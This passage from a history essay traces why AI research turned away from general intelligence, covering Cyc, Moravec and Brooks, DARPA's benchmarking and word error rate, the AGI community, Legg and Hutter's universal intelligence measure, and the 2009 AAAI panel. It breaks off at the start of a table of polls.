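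The difficulty is knowing what is relevant without first examining everything. Dreyfus argued that rules couldn't supply this knowledge because relevance depends on context, and a program would need further rules to recognise the context, and so on without end. Drew McDermott, the Yale researcher who had worried about crackpottery in 1976, replied that people often miss consequences too, so a machine doesn't need to be perfect. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this doesn't explain where a machine should stop looking.

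Fodor's answer seems right to me, but it only covers machines that store what they know as separate sentences and reason over them. People can judge what is relevant well enough to do everyday tasks such as making tea, so some mechanism can do it. The frame problem was a good reason to doubt the methods of the time, but it doesn't justify concluding that no computer could ever judge relevance.

### Cyc

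Lenat thought that entering the missing common sense by hand would overcome brittleness. In 1984 he began the Cyc project at a Texas research consortium that American computer firms had set up to compete with Japan. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named brittleness and the labour of entering knowledge as the two main limits on large programs. They planned to build a knowledge base that would overcome both "over the coming decade". Lenat expected to enter millions of facts and rules, after which the program would learn for itself by reading and running its own experiments.

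Lenat (1995) gave examples of the facts his staff had typed in. Nobody eats while asleep. A person's nose is normally visible and the heart is not. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts because their writers assume that every reader knows them.

By the end of the planned decade, the staff had spent about 100 person-years on the project and entered roughly a million statements by hand, according to the progress report *CYC*. Lenat kept working on it until his death in 2023. In the critical history *Cyc*, Liu puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu as writing that the takeoff in learning Lenat had repeatedly predicted never came.

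Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It had learned from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and it had the common-sense rule that people who sit together know each other. Lenat wanted Cyc to make this sort of inference, but it is far less than a machine educating itself.

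Cyc is the most thorough test yet of the idea that common sense is a long list of facts. Its failure is strong evidence that entering those facts by hand doesn't work, but much weaker evidence that machines can't acquire them another way. Language models later learned a great many of them from ordinary text.

### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's robots

Some researchers thought the problems began with seeing and moving, which are more basic than common sense. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox, because it reverses the usual idea of what is hard.

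Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been under pressure to see, move and avoid danger for hundreds of millions of years, so the large parts of the brain that do this work are highly refined. People don't notice how much these parts do because they work unconsciously. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and humans are not yet very good at it. That is why it feels difficult to them, and why a machine can match them with far less computation.

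Moravec's paradox helps to explain why the founders were so confident. They had started with chess and logic, which educated people find hard, and assumed that the rest would be easier. But the paradox is only about which tasks are harder for computers, so it can't be used to predict when computers will be able to do them. Moravec himself expected computers to match the human brain within a few decades.

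Rodney Brooks of MIT made a similar argument in "Intelligence without representation", which he circulated in 1987 and published in 1991. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that get around well in a changing world, and very little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. Brooks inferred that the later abilities must be fairly simple once the earlier ones are in place. He also accused his colleagues of doing the hard part themselves. A researcher who describes a room to a program as a short list of labelled objects has already recognised the objects and decided what matters.

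Brooks proposed building complete robots that worked in ordinary rooms, and adding abilities one layer at a time. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors fairly directly and could override the layers below, which otherwise kept running. No part of the robot held a full description of the room. If something moved, the robot sensed it again, so it had no list of beliefs to update and the frame problem hardly arose.

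The robots moved around cluttered offices well, and one of them collected empty drink cans. Critics objected that nothing suggested the approach would extend to reasoning. In a 1991 reply titled "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?", the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that many human activities depend on concepts. A robot that only reacts to what its sensors pick up can't easily plan next week's journey or discuss something that isn't there. Dreyfus was sympathetic to Brooks but thought the robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings and never had to work out what had become relevant. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, was more hopeful that such robotics could help with the problem.

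The evidence so far favors the objectors. In 1993 Brooks began work on Cog, a humanoid robot meant to develop more human abilities, but it never came close to adult reasoning. His evolutionary argument also has a gap. Many animals have had excellent senses for hundreds of millions of years without developing language, so the final step may be hard to reproduce even if it happened quickly in our ancestors.

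### Governments pay for general aims again

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would run many logical inferences in parallel. Its planners hoped these machines would converse in ordinary language, translate, and interpret pictures. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing programme, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and chose three military projects to motivate the research: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

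Both programmes assumed that faster parallel hardware would remove much of the difficulty. McCarthy (1985) doubted that such hardware would "by itself generate new ideas", and said this doubt was more relevant to DARPA than to the philosopher he was writing to. He was largely right. The Japanese project cost roughly $400 million and produced working parallel machines and the software to program them, but not computers that conversed or translated like people. Few customers wanted the machines, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

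DARPA got more for its money, including advances in speech recognition and parallel computing. Its vehicle followed roads at low speed but had trouble with shadows and changing light, and the agency wound the project down in the late 1980s. By then DARPA had largely given up on combining the parts into a general machine intelligence. Jacob Schwartz, who was sceptical of AI, took over its computing office in 1987 and cut AI funding sharply.

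The market for AI hardware collapsed in the same year. Most American AI researchers wrote programs in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive computers designed to run it. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. This was a commercial failure more than a scientific one, but investors lost much of their confidence in AI.

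The episode helps distinguish between explanations for the field's neglect of general intelligence. When governments offered money for ambitious aims, researchers took it, which suggests that a lack of funding had been holding some of them back. But a decade of generous funding didn't bring general intelligence noticeably closer, so a lack of money wasn't the only obstacle. This is an imperfect test, however, because DARPA insisted on military demonstrations.

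### Promising less

Drew McDermott had warned his colleagues about their promises before the boom began. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), he complained that researchers named parts of their programs things like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the program understood. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood. He thought the name of another program, the General Problem Solver, had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been more honest.

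McDermott was warning that a program's name describes what its author hopes it will do, and that only its performance is evidence of whether it does. He was an AI researcher who wanted the field to succeed, so he is hard to dismiss as a hostile outsider.

He returned to the subject in 1984, on a conference panel about the possible "dark ages" of AI. He described a deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years, and asked the audience to imagine that Strategic Computing collapsed, the Fifth Generation went nowhere and the new companies failed. People in the field were already calling this prospect an "AI winter", a sharp fall in funding for AI and confidence in it. Polit, whose employer had one of the boom's few clear successes, also ended his account by warning against inflated expectations.

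Much of what McDermott had imagined happened within a decade. Many researchers concluded that promising general intelligence endangered the whole field, because sponsors who felt misled also stopped funding modest projects. By the early 1990s some avoided the words "artificial intelligence" in their proposals, and a growing number were turning to statistical methods whose progress they could measure.

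## 1988 to 2005: how narrow, measurable problems became normal work

American AI researchers first learned to measure their work year by year in speech recognition, a field with a poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs, whose committee had turned the government against machine translation, wrote that speech recognition attracted money much as "schemes for turning water into gasoline" did. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. He also thought a general dictation machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. The American government funded almost no research on speech recognition or translation until the mid-1980s, apart from one programme between 1972 and 1975.

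DARPA's favoured laboratories had an easier time. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remember the agency's "patient money", which came with no deliverables. They judged a program by watching it, and one recalled that the usual measure of success was "Oh my God it does that?" *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of how AI researchers have judged progress, reproduces an interview in which Feigenbaum said DARPA's staff found his group's attempts to justify its research to the military so silly that they wrote the justifications themselves. The 1969 law on military relevance may therefore have changed Stanford's paperwork more than its research. In the 1980s, some programme managers who couldn't assess the work watched the speakers for signs of nervousness instead.

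### Shared data, a hidden test and one score

DARPA's new approach was to give every team the same test. Koch and Peterson credit a programme manager, Allen Sears, with proposing it in 1985, while Mark Liberman, a linguist then at Bell Labs, credits Charles Wayne, who organised the first competition in 1987. Researchers came to call the approach the common task method, and later benchmarking.

The organisers chose a task and gave every team the same recordings, with correct transcripts, for building its system. They kept back other recordings that no team had heard. On the test date, each team ran its system on these and sent in the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral government agency, scored them all the same way. The winner could expect a grant, but every team had to explain its methods to the others. Then the organisers repeated the test with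 new recordings. For the 1998 test on broadcast news, NIST supplied three hours of randomly selected stories.

Keeping the test hidden guards against luck. Suppose a team has a hundred versions of a system, each of which gets 90 per cent of answers right in the long run. If the team can try them all on the same 1,000 test questions and report the best score, that score will be about 92.4 per cent by chance alone. With a hidden test, the team has to choose a version before it sees the questions.

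The score for speech was the word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with the correct one so that they differ in as few places as possible. It counts the words that the system substituted (*S*), dropped (*D*) or inserted (*I*), and divides the total by *N*, the number of words in the correct transcript:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

For example, someone says "the meeting will start at nine on Monday in Boston", which is ten words, and the system writes "the meeting will start at five on Monday Boston". It has substituted one word, dropped another and added none, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 20 per cent. Researchers knew the measure was crude. It counts both errors equally, although writing "five" for "nine" would send people to the meeting at the wrong time and dropping "in" would do no harm.

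It still settled an argument over whether statistical or rule-based systems worked better. In 1987 BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a statistical system called a hidden Markov model against a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon, and won narrowly. The next year the organisers invited five more teams, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, such as the successive parts of a sound. Each state has a probability of leading to each other state and of producing each kind of audible signal. Researchers estimate these probabilities from transcribed recordings instead of writing rules. To choose between possible transcripts, the system multiplies the probability of the sound given the words by the probability of the words, which comes from a separate language model. Suppose the probability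 of the sound is 0.3 given "line" and 0.2 given "nine". After "start at", the language model gives "line" a probability of 0.0001 and "nine" a probability of 0.01. The products are 0.00003 for "line" and 0.002 for "nine", so the system writes "nine".

These models dated from the 1960s. John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss the models as "dumb engineering". The models started winning once they were judged in a new way, which suggests that incentives had affected what researchers took seriously. But computers had also become fast enough, and recordings plentiful enough, to train them.

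### What the number was good for

A programme manager could use the word error rate to show even officials who knew nothing about speech that their money was producing progress. NIST's chart *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* plots error rates for the tasks from 1988 to 2003 on one page, on a scale from 100 per cent down to 1 per cent. The early tasks used read speech and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Later ones included telephone conversations, news broadcasts and foreign languages. Liberman thought no other kind of speech programme could have won American funding in the mid-1980s.

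The number was just as convenient for reviewers and students. Two reviewers who disagreed about whether a theory of language was deep could still both see that a system had reduced errors from 20 per cent to 18. A doctoral student could start with existing data and a known best score, and find out within months whether an idea worked. Some researchers resented the testing at first, and one told Liberman that it was "like being in first grade again". But Liberman also recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and that many groups took part without any funding.

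Nobody could produce a similar number for general intelligence. The word error rate works because *N* is known. For general intelligence, *N* would have to cover everything people can do, and no one had a list of those things or a way to decide how much cooking should count relative to algebra. If researchers had settled for ten sample tasks, someone could have scored well by bundling ten narrow programs. The Turing test is harder to cheat in that way, but it gives little information about programs that are far from passing. If judges spot every machine within a minute, a funder can't tell whether this year's machines are better than last year's. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that began in 1991, used a restricted Turing test. Some entrants did well by dodging questions, and Minsky offered $100 to anyone who could get the contest stopped.

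According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), the makers of many current benchmarks present results as progress towards AGI and claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly, but most of these benchmarks test scientific subjects, especially mathematics.

### From narrow tasks to a monoculture

Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that benchmarking led to an "epistemic monoculture", a field devoted to one approach and one value, predictive accuracy. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA and NIST staff who had introduced the competitions, and read archives and professional magazines. They also analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, searching titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords linked to five approaches. They then used a statistical model to estimate when the rate of publication on each approach changed.

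The number of papers on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began rising rapidly in 2013, the year after such a network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Output on the other approaches stayed roughly flat while the field grew, so their share shrank. Koch and Peterson think benchmarking was partly responsible for this shift. If researchers can publish prominently only by beating the best score, their safest choice is to make small changes to the current record holder. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, apparently a later version of the study, adds that large neural networks are so opaque that slower ways of judging research, such as peer review, became harder to use.

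Benchmarking doesn't always lead researchers to use the same methods. For 25 years after the first speech competition, they competed on benchmarks using various methods, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. None was far ahead in accuracy, and journal editors and theorists also cared about how efficiently a program learned or how simple it was. The field's goal, however, narrowed early. In Koch and Peterson's account, benchmarking turned AI researchers from people trying to build general intelligence into engineers working on specific tasks.

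This earlier change matters more for the neglect of general intelligence. The count of papers can't be used to test it, because the count starts six years after the first competition and its keywords track methods rather than aims. The claim rests on documents and on what people remembered decades later. Many leading figures from AI's first decades had died, so Koch and Peterson interviewed their former students. They also interviewed people who had run the competitions or built the winning systems, and these people have some reason to remember the change as a success. Koch and Peterson's list of conferences leaves out the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the oldest general meetings in the field. They also had no AI field without benchmarks to compare with this one.

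*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats the monoculture criticism but takes it from Koch and Peterson, so it is not independent support. The best-documented finding is that methods became less varied after 2013. Benchmarking plausibly drew people away from general intelligence in the 1990s, and several witnesses describe something like this, but nobody has measured it.

### Subfields, customers and grants

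AI was already splitting into separate communities, and each could choose its own tests. Researchers who studied learning held their first international workshop in 1981, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). David Aha, a graduate student, later put a collection of datasets online, and people began ranking their algorithms on them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The test sets in Aha's collection were open to everyone, unlike DARPA's recordings, so the best scores should have owed a lot to luck, but the method worked much better than statisticians had reason to expect.

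In 1996, Doyle and colleagues described the state of AI and listed ten areas of the field. Work on whole minds had a recognised place in just one of them, cognitive modelling, which included building integrated systems that replicate features of human cognition. Language, vision, learning and information retrieval each had their own conferences. A single system that could see, talk and plan would have needed reviewers from several of these communities, and would probably have scored below specialised systems on all of their tests.

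The field's growth also played a part. The language researchers in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remember conferences where everybody knew everybody, and they date the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, a decade after DARPA's first competition. Part of the gap may be because speech researchers adopted the method first. Several of the language researchers said benchmarks helped people keep track of progress when the field became too large to do so by conversation. If they are right, benchmarking would probably have spread to some extent even without pressure from DARPA.

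Customers wanted particular products. Banks and telephone companies could use a program that recognised digits or read handwriting, whether or not its methods worked for anything else. American agencies and Microsoft wanted translation, and neither had asked for a machine that understood language in general. Buyers could influence even small choices within a field, such as the direction of translation. The agencies wanted to know what the rest of the world was saying, so they paid mainly for translation into English. Microsoft wanted to sell software abroad, and one of its researchers gave that as his reason for working on translation out of English.

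Government projects typically ran for about five years. A speech team could promise lower error rates within that time, then apply again with a harder task. Speech and language researchers kept nearly continuous funding for three decades this way. A team working on general intelligence had no such intermediate results to promise, so funding pushed researchers towards narrow work. Funders still had some interest in basic questions, however. In April 1994 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a meeting to help DARPA, then briefly called ARPA again, define an agenda for what AAAI called foundational AI research.

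### Solved problems and the name AI

Many AI researchers complained of an "AI effect", in which people stopped calling a problem AI once a program had solved it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." By this reasoning, a working speech recogniser is just signal processing and a winning chess program is just fast search.

Relabelling a solved problem was often reasonable, even if it can seem unfair to AI. Pierce had thought that dictation would take a native speaker's intelligence. By the late 1990s, shops sold dictation programs that made many mistakes but were useful, and they had nothing like that intelligence. This suggested that the task needed less intelligence than he had supposed. Simon and his colleagues had expected great chess to reveal the core of intelligence, but the methods a computer used to beat the world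 champion in 1997 were of little use for holding a conversation or tidying a room.

The AI effect could still hurt research on general intelligence, because sponsors gave the original goal little credit for useful results. But the evidence for the effect is mostly anecdotal and comes largely from people who felt AI deserved more credit.

Some researchers themselves avoided the term "AI". Makhoul remembered that after the expert systems boom "'AI' became a dirty word, because of overhyping". In the New York Times' *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005), John Markoff reported that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term for fear of seeming "wild-eyed dreamers". Five robot vehicles had just completed a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert, and Markoff presented this as the re-emergence of a field that had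 overpromised for decades.

Both statements are recollections of the worst years, and neither gives the number of people who changed what they called their work. AI did lose much of its popularity. Conference attendance soared in the mid-1980s, and from 1995 it held steady at a much lower level, though thousands of people still attended conferences with AI in the title. But the decline reflects the collapse of the expert systems business as well as any embarrassment. The name "machine learning" doesn't prove that researchers were avoiding the term "AI" either, since they had already used "machine learning" for their 1981 workshop, before the boom and the bust.

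A researcher could drop the term "artificial intelligence" from a proposal on reading postcodes and still be interested in human-level machines. Nilsson's account of colleagues who feared for their respectability is better evidence that researchers avoided the goal itself, because he was describing what they chose to work on. The small group that later adopted the name AGI tells similar stories about its own treatment. These accounts give good reason to think that grand ambitions could damage researchers' reputations in the 1990s, but they are testimony, and nobody has shown how much research this prevented.

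### The founders' complaints

Nilsson had predicted in 1995 that the field would soon return to general programs. He was still waiting in 2005, when he proposed an "employment test" in an article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" The test would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. It was an attempt to give general intelligence a numerical score, as speech recognition already had. Nilsson saw that engineers could raise the score by automating one job at a time, so he argued for a single system that would start with a modest set of built-in abilities and that people could educate to do many jobs. The proposal was sensible, but it didn't solve the funding problem, because such a system might have gone many years without being able to do any job.

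McCarthy had himself asked for stricter standards of research in a 1984 message as president of AAAI, but he objected to what people chose to evaluate. In 1997 he compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which scientists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He also complained that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many colleagues to redefine AI to exclude human-level intelligence. He was less dogmatic about how to reach it. In lecture slides on human-level AI, he called his own logic-based approach the most awkward "except for all the others that have been tried". He accepted that a learning system might reach human-level performance without anyone understanding how.

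Minsky was the bluntest of the three. In 2003 he told an audience that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". He complained that no computer had common sense and that graduate students were wasting years soldering and repairing robots instead of making them smarter.

All three men were founders or early leaders who thought the field had abandoned their goal, so they were not neutral. But they were also among its most respected members, and fear of looking foolish doesn't seem to have kept them quiet. The risk to reputation was probably greater for people without permanent jobs. The three men's complaints also count against the idea that everyone in the mainstream thought general intelligence was too hard to be worth attempting. McCarthy thought it very difficult and still wanted more people to work on it.

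Defenders of narrow work thought it was better science. In *Artificial Intelligence: What Works and What Doesn't?* (1997), Frederick Hayes-Roth argued that a field should be able to show incremental progress, though not necessarily every week. Much of the early work on general programs had failed to meet that standard, because methods that worked on simple examples broke down on harder ones. Testing a method on new data at least shows whether it works beyond the examples its designers had in mind.

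The defenders also argue that narrow work produced the tools for general systems. Koch and Peterson, who otherwise criticize benchmarking, accept this. They write that recent AI has moved closer to the founders' goal because researchers concentrated on commercial tasks, rather than because they were left free to explore. For example, speech researchers used language models to choose between words such as "nine" and "line". Engineers later trained much larger ones to predict text and found that they could do many other tasks.

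This is strong evidence that narrow work was not wasted, but it doesn't show that neglecting the general goal was the best policy. Nobody knows what Nilsson's educable systems would have achieved with thirty years of steady funding, and the language models of the 2020s resemble his proposal more than they resemble a speech recogniser. The nearest comparison is Cyc, which kept a general aim throughout these years and achieved far less, but its staff entered its knowledge by hand, whereas Nilsson wanted a system that people could teach.

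## 1997 to 2013: a small AGI community and why others ignored it

While Nilsson, McCarthy and Minsky were urging the mainstream to return to its original goal, a few other researchers gave that goal a new name. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. It attracted little notice. Around 2001, several people who wanted to build general systems decided to write a book together and needed a title. Most accounts credit Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel with arriving at the same phrase in about 2002. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, also credit Peter Voss, another contributor to the book. Voss (2002) already used the abbreviation "AGI" in *Essentials of general intelligence* that August, when the book's planned main title was still "Real AI".

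The name AGI was partly a protest against the field's direction. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that the "vast bulk" of the field worked on narrow AI. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Emerj in *Putting the horse before the cart* that he disliked the new term at first because AI "should be general by definition". He accepted it when he realised that most people in the field no longer used "AI" that way.

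The book came out in 2006, and about 40 researchers attended a workshop on AGI in Washington that May. They then started their own conferences in 2008 and their own journal in 2009 because the mainstream did not widely accept their view, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online guide that Wang still updates. This gave them somewhere to publish, but mainstream researchers rarely had to read their work. That work was spread across several unrelated projects, including brain simulations, systems of logic and designs for a whole mind. Wang concedes that the community has never converged on a common objective or technology.

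Goertzel told Musser in 2026 that he was taken for "a nutcase" in the 1990s, before the community had a name. The stigma had weakened by the mid-2000s. Goertzel (2007) noted several recent workshops on human-level intelligence at mainstream AI conferences. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, helped to organise one at NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences. He recalls in a newsletter, also called *Artificial General Intelligence*, that the topic was controversial. Wang describes it as less taboo by then but still far from popular.

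Interest in general intelligence did not grow quickly once the subject became more respectable, as it should have if fear of ridicule had been the main obstacle. Goertzel gave another reason in 2007, when he called the amount of research on adaptive, self-reflecting systems distressingly small and added, "It's just hard." He had reason to blame prejudice, so this admission is more convincing than his stories about being dismissed.

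Voss and Jovanović put more weight on incentives. Academics need publications, companies need impressive demonstrations, and both try to beat existing benchmarks, where an early general system would do very badly. Voss runs a company that builds such systems, so he is not neutral, but his account is consistent with what happened in speech recognition.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

General intelligence still had no agreed score. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a mathematical one, which became the community's best-known formal idea. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a numerical reward, so chess is an environment that pays for winning. Legg and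 Hutter write an agent as π, an environment as μ, and the agent's intelligence as Υ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

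Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

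Suppose there are only two environments. One is a game with two buttons that rewards the player for alternating between them, and its shortest program is 3 bits long. The other is chess, whose shortest program is 10 bits long. Real programs are far longer, but small numbers keep the arithmetic readable. A simple learning program keeps statistics on which actions have earned rewards, given its last two moves. It soon masters the button game but is hopeless at chess. A program specialized for chess plays it perfectly but presses the same button every time in the button game.

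| | Button game | Chess | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/1,024 | |
| Learner's expected reward | 0.8 | 0.05 | |
| Learner's weighted score | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.10005 |
| Specialist's expected reward | 0 | 1 | |
| Specialist's weighted score | 0 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |

The learner scores about a hundred times as much as the specialist. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. This matches the ordinary distinction between generality and skill.

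But the ranking depends heavily on the weights. If the two environments counted equally, the specialist would win 1 to 0.85. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also admit that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. A machine could then overtake people on this measure while still being unable to do most human jobs.

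### Why nobody can compute it

No program can calculate *K* in every case. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that goes through all strings of 0s and 1s in order, calculates *K* for each, and prints the first string whose shortest program is more than a million bits long. This searching program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. Legg and Hutter label each environment with a string of 0s and 1s, so their measure has the same problem.

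A researcher can find a short program for an environment but can't generally prove that no shorter one exists. Some shorter candidates may still be running after a year, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. This matters because a program just 10 bits shorter would multiply the environment's weight by 1,024. Even if *K* were known, nobody could test an agent in infinitely many environments.

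Legg and Hutter acknowledged all this and called their measure a definition, not a test. They suggested replacing *K* with a complexity measure that also accounts for running time, which a computer can calculate. José Hernández-Orallo had already done this in his C-test, in which people continue sequences of letters. One of the easier items is a, d, g, j, with the answer m. The results looked reasonable, but the test involves only prediction, not action. Four years later, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) still described building a practical test from the definition as "not straightforward".

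The measure clarified the goal for researchers, but they couldn't use it to tell whether this year's program was better than last year's. It also didn't give them a design they could build, because no computer can run the agent with the highest possible score. That agent, which Hutter had named AIXI, considers every possible environment and future before each action.

Legg and Hutter also reported that the most common criticism when they presented the work at conferences was that it was obviously wrong, and the next most common was that it was obviously right and everybody knew it already. One of the two researchers followed a critic out of the building and down the street, begging for an explanation, and never got one. This is their own account of their critics, but it suggests that some researchers rejected the idea without examining it. Those who found it familiar had a better case, because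 Legg and Hutter accept that the equation follows fairly directly once someone accepts the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards.

### Eight objections

Wang and Goertzel answered the usual objections to their research in "Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence", the introduction to the proceedings of the 2006 workshop. Wang's guide lists eight objections, starting with the claim that AGI is impossible. Wang thinks such doubts often come from misconceptions about what AGI researchers are attempting or what computers can do. This is a fair answer to people who claim to have proved that machines can't think, because none of those proofs is generally accepted. It doesn't show that AGI is possible, but human brains are some evidence that a physical system can be generally intelligent.

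Other critics said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Wang and Goertzel replied that they meant a system that "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", not one that can already solve every problem. This clears up a misunderstanding, but the definition is too strong. People can't learn to solve every problem, and if a machine failed, its designers could always say that it had lacked the proper experience. It would have been enough to point out that the same person can learn to cook, drive and do algebra, so there is a kind of breadth to reproduce, whether it comes from one mechanism or many.

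Critics were right that general systems did worse than special-purpose ones at almost any task a customer would pay for. The best answer comes from Legg and Hutter, who point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. That adaptability matters little to a bank that wants to read the same kind of cheque for the next ten years. Customers therefore had good reason to buy narrow systems, but that was a poor reason for a whole field to stop studying general ones.

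Some mainstream researchers felt that the field was already working on AGI, one part at a time. Wang disagrees, describing AI as loosely related subfields that have no common foundation and whose techniques are hard to combine. He was right about the subfields but underrated what they might produce. Language models, for example, began as one such part.

Many people who accepted the goal thought it was too early to work on it. Goertzel believed in 2006 that researchers had enough tools to attempt detailed designs. His critics have mostly turned out to be right, because the general systems of the 2020s came from neural networks trained with far more data and computing power than anyone had in 2006, not from the community's designs. Even so, the few dozen people exploring the question used few of the field's resources. One of them, Legg, was working at DeepMind by 2011.

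In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *AGI skepticism*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that human-level AI would arrive in the next couple of centuries. He called life and intelligence "far more complex than the current singularitarians seem to believe." Singularitarians expect machines to overtake people soon and transform the world. Hofstadter's argument from complexity is incomplete, because intelligence could be much more complex than enthusiasts think and human-level AI could still be decades away rather than centuries. To get a date, he would also have needed to estimate how fast methods and computers would improve.

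The field's history supported the charge that AGI was nothing but hype. Wang's guide treats any date for AGI as a personal opinion, but others in the community were less restrained. In 2014, Goertzel published a book called *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. Titles like that gave mainstream researchers a reason to distrust the community's forecasts, though a bad forecast is little evidence of whether the research is worth doing.

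Critics also called the research unfruitful, and this was the community's weakest point. Voss and Jovanović respond that cognitive architectures, which are designs for a complete mind, never received much funding. But they also think the existing ones are too inefficient and lack a deep theory of learning.

The last objection on the list is that AGI is dangerous. Wang says that AGI meetings have discussed safety from the beginning, that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, and that the way to solve the remaining problems is to speed up the research. That conclusion doesn't follow, because faster research could also bring the danger closer. Fear of AGI also can't explain why people ignored it, since a critic who thinks AGI is too dangerous to build has to believe that someone might succeed.

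### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, asked a group of leading AI researchers to consider the field's long-term future. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. They were generally sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines at an accelerating rate, and about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, they still saw value in more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems will do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

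Doubting an intelligence explosion, as the panel did, is different from doubting human-level AI, though people sometimes cite the panel as evidence that the mainstream dismissed AGI. A researcher could expect machines to match people by 2050 and still think they would improve only gradually afterwards. The panel shows that by 2009 senior figures could discuss the subject under the name of the field's main American society.

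### What the polls found

Four polls between 2006 and 2013 asked when AI might reach general intelligence. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, ran the largest. Their 2016 paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, also describes the other three. One of these took place at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, and the organisers had never published its results.

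| Poll | Answers | Response rate | What it asked about | Result |
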